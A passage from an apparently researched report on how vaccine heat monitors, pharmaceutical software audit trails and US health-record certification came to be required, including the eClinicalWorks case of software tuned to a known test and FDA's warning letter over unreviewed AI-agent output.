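The feared price rise does not seem to have happened. Prusik (2015), presenting for Temptime, used UNICEF figures to calculate the price of a monitor as a percentage of the price of a ten-dose vial of oral polio vaccine. The target in 1989 was 10 percent, and the actual figure was 5.69 percent in 1996, 3.60 percent in 2001 and 2.13 percent in 2015. As a supplier, Temptime had an interest in showing a low percentage, and the percentage would also fall if the vaccine became more expensive. Still, PATH's *The vaccine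 vial monitor* puts the original cost at only a few cents a vial.

Manufacturers would almost certainly not have added the monitor without the requirement, because they gained nothing from it commercially and rich countries weren't asking for it. Gilchrist's study includes a useful comparison with Uniject, a prefilled single-use syringe. PATH developed Uniject too, field-tested it and licensed it to a large syringe company, and it had obvious advantages for midwives and village health workers. UNICEF issued some tenders for vaccines in Uniject but never made it a general requirement. More than 20 years after its invention, only four makers of hepatitis B vaccine and one maker of tetanus vaccine had adopted it. The comparison isn't clean, because Uniject added more to the price of a dose and took up more room in refrigerators, but the monitor spread much further even though it had no commercial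 appeal either.

Gilchrist was not a neutral observer, because a joint project of WHO and PATH commissioned the study and it drew on Gilchrist's own experience in the vaccine industry. Much of its account of manufacturers' motives is inference, but the dates and the list of objections are more reliable.

### Buyers outside the requirement

Heat monitors spread less easily than the C2 audit functions, which cost vendors almost nothing to copy. A vaccine maker has to buy a monitor for each vial, so it had reason to supply them only to customers who insisted. Manufacturers therefore worried about keeping separate stocks with and without monitors.

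PAHO was the largest developing-country buyer not to require monitors. Gilchrist found that it had "no demand" for them, though it was one of the two agencies that dominated purchasing for poorer countries. PAHO's *Guidelines for healthcare workers on the proper interpretation of vaccine vial monitors* explains the labels to staff who come across them, but tells them to keep following national rules on continuous temperature monitoring because PAHO has issued no statement on using the monitors. It also describes the monitor as a device triggered when the temperature rises above a set level, so that any change of colour means exposure to high temperatures. This conflicts with the WHO times, under which a polio vaccine label reaches its discard point after 140 days at 8 °C, the top of the normal storage range. A health worker who followed PAHO's description could easily distrust good vaccine.

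Countries that bought their own vaccines were also outside UNICEF's tenders. They could ask for monitors, as Debbie Kristensen of PATH advised at the 2001 meeting, but each had to negotiate for itself. Some buyers chose monitors even though no UNICEF tender required them. Beijing's disease control centre, for example, introduced them for its flu vaccine programme in 2014, according to Prusik.

### Did health workers read the labels correctly?

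The labels were meant to reduce vaccine waste, but early reports described health workers adding to it by being too cautious. In several East African countries, they threw away polio vaccine as soon as the square had darkened a little, well before it matched the ring. Staff at some central stores rejected whole batches because the squares did not exactly match the first picture on a training chart.

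The discard point was hard to judge. At the 2001 meeting, Anthony Battersby said users had "a real problem" when the square was just lighter or just darker than the ring, and asked whether it could go from grey to black instead. Ted Prusik, from the label's manufacturer, replied that the chemistry allowed only shades of blue-purple. Hans Everts of WHO said African health workers trained for polio campaigns knew how to read the monitor, but some didn't use it in their routine work.

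More recent studies suggest that the problem has persisted in some places. *Gaps in vaccine management practices during vaccination outreach sessions in rural settings* (2023) combined interviews with observation at 16 health facilities in southwestern Uganda. Staff at eight of them did not check the monitor while preparing to take vaccines to outlying communities. Most of the health workers interviewed said they did not know how to check it, and some did not know what it was. *Cold Chain Management by Healthcare Providers at a District in Ghana* (2021) found readable monitors on every vaccine in the refrigerator at eight of 12 facilities. At others, labels had partly or completely come off, which the study attributed to melting ice and faulty refrigerators. Both samples are too small and local to show how common these problems are across Africa or worldwide. But they do show that even when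 a vial reaches a clinic with the right label, staff may not check it or be able to.

Results are better when a programme is organised around the monitor. Indonesia let midwives keep hepatitis B vaccine at home and carry it to newborns without ice. They delivered about a million doses this way in two years. PATH followed the work in three provinces and found no monitors past the discard point. *Controlled temperature chain for vaccination in low- and middle-income countries* (2022) reviewed programmes that deliberately took vaccines out of the cold chain. In ten of the studies, the monitor was the only check on the vaccine's condition. Training often took less than a day. The difficulty of the task is therefore unlikely to explain the Ugandan result.

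There is less evidence on waste. UN News' *UN agencies call for increased use of vaccine monitors* (2007) reported that health programmes had used nearly two billion monitors since 1996 and saved at least $5 million a year, an estimate publicised by the two agencies promoting the monitors. Two billion monitors over 11 years is about 180 million a year, which at three cents each would cost $5.5 million a year, so the savings in vaccine roughly covered the cost of the monitors. The stronger case for them is that they stop health workers from giving children vaccine that no longer works and allow vaccination in places without ice, though both benefits are hard to measure.

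The readings can also expose faults further up the supply chain. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, monitors revealed 80,000 heat-damaged doses of polio vaccine, and the investigation that followed found previously unknown problems in the cold chain. But using the readings this way takes extra work, because the record is normally thrown away with the vial. On freeze-dried vaccines, the label is on the cap or the neck of the ampoule, which the health worker discards when opening the vaccine. Kristensen recommended that countries add a space to their stock forms for doses discarded because of the monitor. *Lessons learned from the deployment of oral cholera vaccine* (2026) describes a project in Bangladesh where staff tracked the monitor stage of the vials in a log book. They also used a second indicator that changes when the temperature passes 40 °C, since an ordinary monitor records total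 heat exposure and cannot show a brief peak.

### What made the requirement enforceable

UNICEF's share of purchases gave manufacturers a reason to negotiate, and the label's low price limited their plausible objections. The monitors were also easy to inspect. A C2 evaluation took experts a year or more, but a storekeeper can see at a glance whether the vials in each delivery have monitors and what colour the monitors are, so manufacturers could not satisfy UNICEF just by promising that the monitors were there.

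The manufacturer also has no way to lighten the square after the vial leaves the factory. WHO's specification for freeze-dried vaccines requires the monitor to be as hard to remove as an ordinary vaccine label. This makes the monitor close to an independent record, like the mail gateway's log in the document agent example, although the vaccine maker attaches it and it doesn't record any heat the vaccine was exposed to earlier. That gap seems to have mattered in India, where people had questioned whether the monitors matched the potency of polio vaccine. Kristensen recalled that a WHO investigation found faults in the laboratory testing and in how people had handled the vaccine before labelling, but none in the monitors. Kristensen's employer had helped to develop the monitor, but anyone relying on the label would still want to know that it doesn't cover the period before it was attached.

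Slow compliance after 2001 showed that UNICEF's power was limited. It was one of very few large buyers, but some vaccines also had very few sellers, and it could not leave children unvaccinated to punish a missing label. It could reject a bid without monitors only if another manufacturer could fill the order.

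## Drug makers, laboratory software and audit trails

Drug makers began asking for audit trails in laboratory software because a regulator required them, whereas UNICEF decided for itself that vaccine vials should carry heat monitors. In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule on electronic records known as 21 CFR Part 11, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule applies to companies that keep the records FDA requires, such as the test results for each batch of a drug. It does not apply to the vendors who write the software, but a drug maker that needs an audit trail cannot comply using software that lacks one.

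The pressure on vendors therefore comes from their customers. FDA inspects the drug maker and can respond to violations by issuing a public warning letter, withholding approval of new products or going to court. To avoid that, the drug maker requires an audit trail in its purchase specification and sends auditors to check how the vendor develops and tests its software.

### What the rule requires

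Section 11.10(e) of the rule calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". AVEVA's *Audit trail* (2025), a page in the manual for the company's industrial software, reproduces the full clause, which has these elements:

- The audit trail must be secure, so the people whose work it records should not be able to alter or erase it.
- The computer must generate it. An analyst's own notes about what changed do not count.
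- It must record the date and time of operators' entries and actions independently, without relying on the operators to report them.
- It must cover actions that create, modify or delete electronic records.
- A change must not obscure earlier information, so a corrected value has to leave the old one readable.
- The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the records it concerns, and let FDA review and copy it.

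This is narrower than the Orange Book's C2 clause, which covered every opening of a file. Under Part 11, a chemist can look at a result and close it without leaving an entry. The Part 11 clause also doesn't require anyone to give a reason for a change. Its largest omission is that it doesn't require anyone at the company to read the audit trail, only that FDA be able to read it.

The software writes the audit trail "independently" only in a weak sense, because the laboratory usually runs the software and holds the administrator's password. The audit trail is therefore not independent in the way the mail gateway's log was.

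Other parts of section 11.10 in the eCFR (the official online edition of US federal regulations) support the audit trail. Companies must validate their systems by testing and documenting that they work as intended and can detect invalid or altered records. They must also limit access to authorised people and be able to give inspectors complete copies of records.

Some of AVEVA's customers must comply with Part 11, so its manual goes through the rule clause by clause, even though AVEVA has no duties under it as a software seller. AVEVA also sells the same platform to water utilities and energy companies, so at least some of what drug makers asked for has reached other industries.

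### Chromatography software before and after 1997

Chromatography is a standard way to measure how much of each substance a sample contains. An instrument separates the components, and a detector records a curve with a peak for each one. The area under a peak indicates the amount. Software called a chromatography data system stores the curve and calculates the areas. To do this, it sets where each peak starts and ends, and an analyst can override those settings. Overrides are sometimes justified because peaks overlap and baselines drift, but they can also turn a failing test result into a passing one.

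Suppose the limit for an impurity in a drug is 0.10 percent of the main ingredient. The main peak has an area of 1,000,000 units and the impurity peak has an area of 1,100, or 0.11 percent, so the batch fails. If the analyst moves the end of the impurity peak and cuts its area by 150 units, the result drops to 0.095 percent and the batch passes. An audit trail that meets Part 11 keeps both results and the time of the change, so a reviewer can ask the analyst for the reason.

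Before the rule, laboratories commonly treated the signed printout as the official record. An analyst could reprocess the data, print the second result and overwrite the first, and the paper file would look complete. Vendors adapted their products after the rule. Agilent, for example, sold a Security Pack that added access controls and audit trails to its ChemStation software. Laboratories that FDA didn't regulate could still buy the basic version. Demand from drug makers therefore led Agilent to offer an optional extra and AVEVA to add a feature to its general product.

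Vendors would probably have built some record of changes anyway, because any scientist may need to know how a result came about. There is better evidence on whether regulation made drug makers ask for more. In *FDA Regulations and Auditing Practices for Software Suppliers at a Pharmaceutical Manufacturer*, Theisen and Neill (2004) reviewed 17 quality audits by one international drug company from 1992 to 2003. They concluded that closer government surveillance caused the company to make greater contractual demands on its suppliers. The study covers only one company, and the demands concerned suppliers' quality management in general. But the audits fall on both sides of 1997, and they document regulation leading to contractual demands, a link people mostly take for granted.

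### How drug makers pooled their supplier audits

Drug makers that bought the same software product each needed much the same audit of its vendor. FDA challenged the industry to find a standard method for assessing the structural integrity of purchased software, meaning roughly whether the vendor had designed, written and tested it in a controlled way. A task group of drug companies, suppliers, auditors and FDA staff developed one. The Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), a non-profit body for pharmaceutical science, published the method in *PDA Technical Report No. 32* (Grigonis, Baldwin and colleagues, 1999).

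The method consisted of a model of the audit process and a common tool for collecting the data. Together, they would let one company's auditors gather evidence in a form that another company could use. According to PDA, buyers could use the resulting report when choosing a product and when validating their own systems.

The Audit Repository Center (ARC) then distributed the reports. Manufacturing Chemist's *Most-commonly requested product audits in compliance with FDA regulations* (2003) lists Eli Lilly, Novartis, Pfizer and dozens of other drug companies among its members. ARC named six vendors, including Agilent, as "Premium Technology Providers" for 2003–04, and said that subscribers most often requested audits of these vendors' compliance with FDA rules, including Part 11. ARC's president, Harvey Greenawalt, had served on the task group that wrote the method, and ARC had an interest in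 reporting strong demand.

Waters, another large maker of chromatography systems, went through one of these audits. According to R&D World's *Waters Completes Pharmaceutical Industry PDA Audit, Joins Audit Repository Center*, PDA-approved auditors reviewed documented evidence of how Waters had validated its software and checked whether the company followed its own development procedures. Customers could order the auditors' report, which was more than 110 pages long, from ARC on a CD-ROM instead of visiting Waters themselves. The lead auditor said Waters had earned the highest marks of any company in 20 years of auditing, though the announcement is promotional.

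A customer could also start an audit. LIMSforum's *Aegis Analytical Into the Audit Repository Center* describes how ARC accepted a report on Aegis, a maker of data-analysis software, from one of the five largest drug companies, which already used the software at two factories. Other ARC members could then read the drug company's findings.

Like the C2 evaluations, this was a third-party assessment. It still depended on vendors being candid with auditors, and a vendor may not be. US prosecutors later alleged, for example, that eClinicalWorks had cheated in the certification of its health-record software. An audit at the vendor's offices also could not show how a laboratory would set up the software after buying it.

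PDA has since retired the technical report and no longer considers it current practice. Shared third-party audits have continued in other forms. In *Supplier assurance*, TraceLink tells customers that the audit firm Qualifyze examined TraceLink's software for the drug industry in January 2025, focusing on validation, data integrity and system controls.

### FDA narrows its enforcement in 2003

Drug companies complained that Part 11 cost far more than anyone had expected when FDA wrote it, discouraged them from adopting new technology, and brought little benefit to public health. Old equipment was a large part of the problem because the 1997 rule made no exception for systems already in use. A laboratory with a working instrument and ten-year-old software might have to replace the software, then validate the replacement.

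In 2003 FDA issued guidance that gave companies much of what they wanted. The agency said it would interpret the rule's scope narrowly and, while it re-examined the rule, would not normally enforce several requirements, including the one for audit trails. It was even more lenient with systems already running when the rule took effect. Companies were to decide whether a system needed an audit trail by assessing the risk to product quality and to the reliability of their records, and to write down their reasons.

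FDA did not withdraw the clause, and the older manufacturing rules still required complete laboratory records. AVEVA's manual accordingly warns customers that records must be reliable even where no rule specifically requires an audit trail. Vendors had already done the programming. Buyers did not lose interest at once, since ARC announced in November 2003, after the guidance, that Part 11 audits were popular.

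The promised re-examination has taken a long time. BioProcess Online (2025) reported in August that FDA was revising Part 11 but had not issued anything.

### Audit trails that laboratories disabled or never read

When FDA inspected Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, in 2005, it found that analysts had changed sample weights and reprocessed chromatograms so that failing results became passing ones. The electronic data did not match the paper records that the company relied on. Able had audit trails, but its quality unit, which was responsible for approving each batch, had released products without reviewing them or the electronic data. Able recalled all its products and filed for bankruptcy the same year.

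In the following decade, FDA inspectors visited laboratories that had left them much less to find. Some had switched off the audit trail on their chromatography systems. In others, several analysts shared one username and password, or ordinary users could delete files. The impurity test shows what each practice does to the evidence:

- If the laboratory has switched off the audit trail, only the passing result of 0.095 percent remains.
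- If analysts share a login, both results survive, but any of the people who know the password could have made the change.
- If nobody reviews the entries, the evidence is complete and the batch goes on sale anyway.

The software could do what the customer had specified, so in a narrow sense none of this was the vendor's failure. But the people with a motive to switch off the audit trail could often do so themselves, or ask a colleague who could. A purchase specification that requires an audit trail without specifying who can disable it does not prevent this. The supplier audits could not prevent it either, because they examined the vendor and the problem was in the customer's laboratory.

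FDA responded in 2018 with guidance that companies should review audit trails as often as the manufacturing rules require them to review the underlying data, which often means before they release a batch. Practice still seems to lag. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an article on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Buta calls the clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry. Buta writes that many quality and IT teams are satisfied once the system logs who changed what and when. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits what inspectors had been finding.

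### Europe's draft rules on locking and reading audit trails

The EU's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. Under the current version, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail, and should review it regularly. A draft replacement, released for consultation in July 2025, has 19 pages, up from five. It was prepared jointly with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates from many countries agree on common standards.

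PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the text of that draft, addresses each of the practices that had defeated audit trails in laboratories.

| What laboratories did | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Switched off the audit trail | The audit trail stays on and locked. If a system does allow deactivation, only an administrator with no part in GMP work can do it, and the act creates an entry |
| Shared logins | Every user has a personal account, and people may share an account only if it is read-only |
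| Changed results without explanation | The system keeps the old and new values and prompts the user for a reason |
| Left the entries unread | Someone not directly involved in the work reviews them, normally before the company releases the batch |

The drafters accept that reading every entry may not be effective. They want reviewers to concentrate on the riskiest changes and look for signs such as repeated tests, omissions and unexplained departures from the process. Software therefore has to let users search and sort the entries, or export them to a tool that can. A vendor that supplies the audit trail as a locked, unsearchable file would not meet the requirement.

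The draft also turns much of what a careful buyer would ask for into a duty to ask for it. A drug maker has to approve a specification for any system it relies on, even a standard product or an online service. The vendor may write the first version, but the drug maker must check it against its own processes and take ownership of it. When a service provider runs the system, the contract should cover:

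- the conditions for auditing the supplier
- the supplier's help during inspections
- an exit plan that leaves the drug maker in control of its data
- the release of new versions, and the customer's chance to test them first

These contract terms determine whether the buyer faces two of the measurement gaps described earlier, records it cannot obtain and versions that change without notice. The drug maker stays fully responsible whatever the vendor has promised in the contract.

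The draft requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", which describes a chemist at a keyboard but not obviously an AI agent that changes a setting through a software connection. A vendor could therefore meet the literal wording without recording the agent's actions, though a drug maker could specify that the audit trail cover them too.

European regulators planned to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide*. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, an interview with staff at the drug maker Roche, reported that the revision was still in progress on 25 November and that Roche was already preparing for it.

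### AI in drug manufacturing

In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that, to help it comply with FDA rules, it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, its procedures and the master records that set out how to produce each product. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, cites the company for failing to review those documents.

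The inspectors had also found that Purolea was distributing drugs without process validation, the evidence that a production process reliably yields what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known of this legal requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. In the letter, FDA called this overreliance. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces or recommends.

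AI was far from the company's only problem. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had already stopped production before FDA sent the letter. The case is still informative because FDA needed no new rule about AI to hold the drug maker responsible for what the agent had written. It relied on the quality unit's existing duty to approve procedures and specifications. The letter is addressed only to the drug maker, and the agent's name is blacked out.

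FDA asked for human approval of the agent's work but not for a record of the prompts and replies. Without that record, nobody outside the company can tell whether the agent really failed to mention validation, or whether anyone had asked about it. A drug maker that wants to answer such questions will need a contract that requires its AI vendor to provide the record.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The earlier ones dealt with whether an AI product was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), so this one extends the agency's attention to AI used in production. FDA does not forbid companies to use AI for this kind of compliance work. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights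 risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) connects the letter to draft guidance from January 2025, under which companies should validate an AI tool for its purpose and keep the documentation with their quality records. Morgan Lewis and DLA Piper are law firms that advise drug companies, and one letter to a small firm is weak evidence of a change in policy.

European regulators started from a stricter position. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a new draft on artificial intelligence that went to consultation with Annex 11, covers only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For less critical work, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

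A buyer of agents might borrow several of the draft's provisions for the models it does allow. The drug maker must have and review the documentation on how a model was tested, even if a supplier trained the model. It must assess every change to the model and justify any decision not to retest. If it has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must keep records of that person's reviews, and the person may have to check every output.

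Such checks can still miss an error that shows up only across many cases. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company had built an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents in its factories. Its quality team approved each rating, and the company kept a record of every decision. A later review compared several months of ratings by site and found that one factory's incidents had all been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this factory did packaging, and the model gave a low score when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the incidents should have been rated high, but each rating had seemed plausible to the person who approved it.

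Regulators may drop the exclusion of language models. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and many respondents wanted regulators to judge each use by its risk instead of ruling out a technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider what safeguards could make generative AI acceptable. Its inspectors' work plan, which *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* summarises, called for a final text to reach the European Commission by the end of 2026, but Annex 22 was still a draft in late November.

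EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for the workshop, includes the question of how drug makers can still vet suppliers, see changes and arrange independent audits when the AI runs in someone else's cloud. Chromatography vendors sold a product that stayed the same until the laboratory installed a new version, and they depended heavily on drug makers' business. Drug makers are now customers for AI agents too, but a vendor that updates one hosted model for every industry at once has much less reason to wait while a drug maker tests the update.

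## US health record subsidies and the eClinicalWorks case

Drug makers asked for audit trails to avoid trouble with the FDA. American doctors and hospitals also asked for them, mostly without knowing it, because the federal government subsidised their purchases of health record software on the condition that they use certified products, and certification required an audit log. The government set this condition without buying the software itself.

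Congress created the subsidy in February 2009 to move medicine from paper to electronic health records (EHRs), and payments began in 2011. An individual practitioner could collect up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), describes the programme as a mix of carrots and sticks. The stick was a cut in Medicare payments, starting in 2015, for practitioners who had not switched. Vendors received none of the subsidy directly, but doctors needed certified software to claim it, so a vendor without a certificate had little to offer doctors who wanted the money.

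### From test script to payment

Two agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the programme. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) set the certification criteria, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) made the payments. A product went through these steps:

1. The vendor could read the standard test scripts in advance. They set out every step it would have to perform.
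2. The vendor signed an attestation to a certification body, which ONC had authorised, that its product met the criteria.
3. An accredited laboratory tested the product by following the scripts.
4. If the product passed, the certification body issued a certificate. The vendor then had to keep the certified functions working accurately, reliably and safely in doctors' offices, and cooperate with later checks.
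5. Each year, the doctor attested to CMS that he or she had used certified software and met a list of objectives for using it. CMS then paid the doctor.

A doctor had no practical way to check the certificate, so the doctor's attestation was only as good as the vendor's.

The first criteria, the 2011 Edition, required software to record the action, date, time, patient and user whenever someone created, changed, viewed or deleted health information. This is broader than Part 11, which does not cover viewing. The 2014 Edition also required software to have its log switched on when installed, let only authorised users switch it off, and prevent anyone from altering or deleting entries. Certified products must also use synchronised clocks, which an auditor needs to match entries from two systems. ONC (2024) kept this requirement when it loosened the technical details.

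These logs would probably have existed without certification. Federal privacy rules already required health providers to record activity in systems that held patient data, and eClinicalWorks, the vendor in the best-documented case, had an audit log by 2009, before ONC had published any criteria. But certification could have ensured that the log recorded activity correctly.

### Sixteen drug codes

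eClinicalWorks is a Massachusetts company whose website claimed more than 850,000 users. Most of what is publicly known about how it obtained its certificate comes from the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, dated 12 May 2017. The department filed the complaint for the limited purpose of settling the case, so no court tested the allegations in it.

The 2014 Edition required electronic prescriptions to carry codes from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose. The codes let the pharmacy's software identify the exact drug the doctor chose. To meet this requirement, a product had to be able to retrieve any code in the RxNorm database.

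According to the complaint, eClinicalWorks learned from the published script which sixteen drugs the tester would prescribe and typed their RxNorm codes into the software. The company signed its attestation on 17 April 2013, the tester prescribed those drugs, and the certification body issued the certificate on 24 July. In doctors' offices, the software sent no RxNorm codes and relied on other drug identifiers, some of them wrong. A business partner warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that some codes did not match the drug descriptions sent with them. In March 2016, eClinicalWorks told customers that such a mismatch could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

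The certification body retested the drug codes in May 2015 using the same script and the same sixteen drugs, and the software passed again. Most customers did not have working RxNorm codes until August 2016.

It had more success with another criterion that spring, when it found that the product failed the requirement to export all patients' records in one batch. Customers had already complained about this, and one employee had written internally that he didn't think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". A practice that can't export its records will find it hard to change vendors, even if its contract allows it to.

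### An audit log with the wrong entries

eClinicalWorks told its certification body that the software generated audit logs for all additions, deletions and changes to patient records. The Department of Justice alleges that the company knew otherwise. In 2009 it acknowledged that the log showed orders for diagnostic imaging, such as scans, as newly created when someone had only modified them. The log also failed to track deletions of some medical orders reliably. In June 2013, with certification under way, the company knew that its access logs did not show the names of imaging orders or what the doctor had ordered.

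Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray on Monday and a colleague changes the order to a CT scan on Tuesday. The log might show two new orders, so someone investigating a complaint could not tell that the second had replaced the first. If the colleague had instead deleted the order, the log might not record the deletion, and in some circumstances the doctor's notes would still show the order as current.

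Unlike with the drug codes, the department does not allege that eClinicalWorks built its log to fit the test. A vendor acting in good faith could pass a script that checks the log after a few common actions and still have a log that fails on imaging orders. Protection against tampering wouldn't help, because it would preserve wrong entries along with correct ones.

The department also alleges that eClinicalWorks lacked reliable version control, so a fault could return in a later version after being fixed, or be fixed for one customer and remain for everyone else. The Orange Book programme had guarded against this by rating each software release separately.

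### The whistleblower and the settlement

The case began on 1 May 2015, when Brendan Delaney sued under the whistleblower provisions of the False Claims Act, which let a private person sue on the government's behalf and share what it recovers. Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* describes him as a software technician formerly employed by New York City. According to a federal court's summary in *PERMENTER et al v. ECLINICAL WORKS LLC* (2022), Delaney alleged that the software failed to document medications reliably, record and track laboratory results, or prevent people from editing patient notes. The summary does not mention the sixteen codes, so government investigators may well have found those themselves. The software passed the retest in the same month that Delaney sued.

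By November 2016, 39,480 providers using the software had attested to CMS that they met the programme's requirements. The department says these providers did not know their attestations were false.

A careful buyer might have called an existing customer before signing a contract, but eClinicalWorks allegedly paid customers up to $250 to act as references and up to $500 for each new provider they brought in. It marked customers who would not speak well of the product as "not referenceable".

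On 31 May 2017 the government announced that eClinicalWorks and certain employees would pay $155 million. Delaney received about $30 million of this. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017) states that the settled claims were only allegations, and a settlement is not a finding of liability. The payment, which also settled the kickback allegations, was roughly $3,900 for each provider who had attested, less than a tenth of the most that one practitioner could collect from Medicare.

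The company also signed what the American Hospital Association (2017) reported as a corporate integrity agreement with the HHS inspector general. For five years, eClinicalWorks had to:

- pay an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls and report to the inspector general every six months
- tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a list of them on its customer website
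- give customers updated versions free of charge
- transfer a customer's data to another vendor, without penalty, if the customer asked

Small practices got these terms only because a technician sued. They could not have negotiated most of them in an ordinary purchase contract, the way a large hospital group could have.

eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor to face such allegations. Phillips & Cohen's *DOJ Joins Whistleblower Case Against EHR Vendor ModMed and Co-Founder* lists later settlements by Practice Fusion, for $145 million, and Greenway, for about $57 million. Prosecutors alleged that Greenway had modified the software it used for its test run. They later alleged that another vendor, NextGen, had passed with the help of an auxiliary product designed only to perform the test scripts. Both companies settled, again without a finding of liability.

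### What hospitals did with their audit logs

The best evidence on how customers used certified logs comes from a survey in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013). Between October 2012 and January 2013, the office sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received Medicare subsidies, and 95 percent replied. Its staff also visited eight hospitals and interviewed four vendors.

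| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The log records each entry or access to a patient's record | 99% |
| The log stays on at all times | 96% |
| The log records each time someone disables it | 61% |
| The hospital can delete the log | 44% |
| The hospital can disable the log | 33% |
| The hospital can edit the log | 11% |

Hospitals said they restricted these powers to certain users, such as system administrators or the vendor's staff. All four vendors said nobody could disable the logs in their products, although one added that a programmer could. These answers appear to conflict with those of the one-third of hospitals that said they could disable their logs. The office did not verify anyone's replies, and some hospitals may have misunderstood their own systems or used other vendors. The 44 percent figure also does not show that vendors were breaking the rule against deletion,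 because hospitals then needed only software certified to the 2011 Edition.

Hospitals read these logs far more than people seem to have read operating system or laboratory logs in the earlier cases. Ninety-five percent of hospitals said they analysed their log data, and 46 percent did so monthly. All eight hospitals that the inspectors visited used the logs to protect privacy, for example by catching staff who had looked up a celebrity, a relative or a colleague. None used them to look for fraudulent bills, which was the inspector general's concern. Privacy law gave hospitals a reason to check who had opened a file, and the logs recorded this directly. Looking for fraud would have taken more staff and more skill. Hospitals complained that vendors provided no guides to the logs and too little training, while vendors said hospitals rarely asked for more.

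Most hospitals let outside bodies such as insurers or auditors see some patient records, but 96 percent of those hospitals did not let them see the audit logs. Even when the logs were complete, an insurer that doubted a bill usually had to trust what the hospital said they showed.

ONC could have required more from the start. In 2006 it had commissioned the research institute RTI International to recommend safeguards against fraud. RTI recommended 60 detailed criteria, a third of them about audit logs. One was that logs should always be on while the software is in use. ONC published the recommendations but left this one out when it wrote its certification criteria. After the survey, it agreed to propose a requirement that logs stay on, but the next edition of the criteria, in 2015, still allowed products that let a limited set of users switch them off.

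### Tests known in advance

With a published test, honest vendors know exactly what to build, every laboratory runs the same procedure, and no vendor can complain of unfair treatment. Certification is also quick, as eClinicalWorks received its certificate 14 weeks after its attestation. A C2 evaluation would have taken much longer, though C2 evaluators also ran their own tests.

Publishing test cases becomes a problem when the tester will never try any others. The certification body was supposed to infer from a sample of sixteen drugs that the software handled the whole vocabulary. Once the vendor knows the sample, passing shows only that the software handles those sixteen drugs, and passing again two years later adds almost no evidence. If doctors prescribed from a list of 10,000 codes and the software handled only those sixteen, a tester who picked one code at random would have had a 99.8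 percent chance of picking a drug the software could not handle. The vendor can know the criterion, the format and the pass mark without knowing which drugs will be tested.

HHS responded in October 2016 with a rule on federal oversight of certification bodies, testing laboratories and vendors. AAPC, a trade association for medical coders, described the rule as a matter of transparency and accountability. Two months later, Congress made testing in real use a condition of certification. ONC's rules for carrying this out required vendors to plan each year how they would test their products in the settings where customers used them, and then to publish the results.

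Such a test could have exposed the missing drug codes, because it covered electronic prescribing. But the vendor designed and ran the test itself, and the test did not cover the audit log criteria. A vendor could therefore meet the condition without ever checking, in a working clinic, whether its log showed a modified imaging order as modified.

ONC has since moved to reduce even these requirements. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* describes how the agency stopped expecting vendors to submit test plans, then in December 2025 proposed abolishing the plans and limiting the reporting of results to certain data-access interfaces. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the same proposal would have removed audit log criteria from certification.

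HHS released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, rather than the 34 proposed, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, reports that the rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, the group that includes the audit log criteria.

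The rule removes a requirement that mattered to buyers of AI. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 facts about that tool. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). After the disclosure requirement ends, a hospital that wants those facts will have to require them in its own contract.

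## US federal agencies and Microsoft's cloud logs

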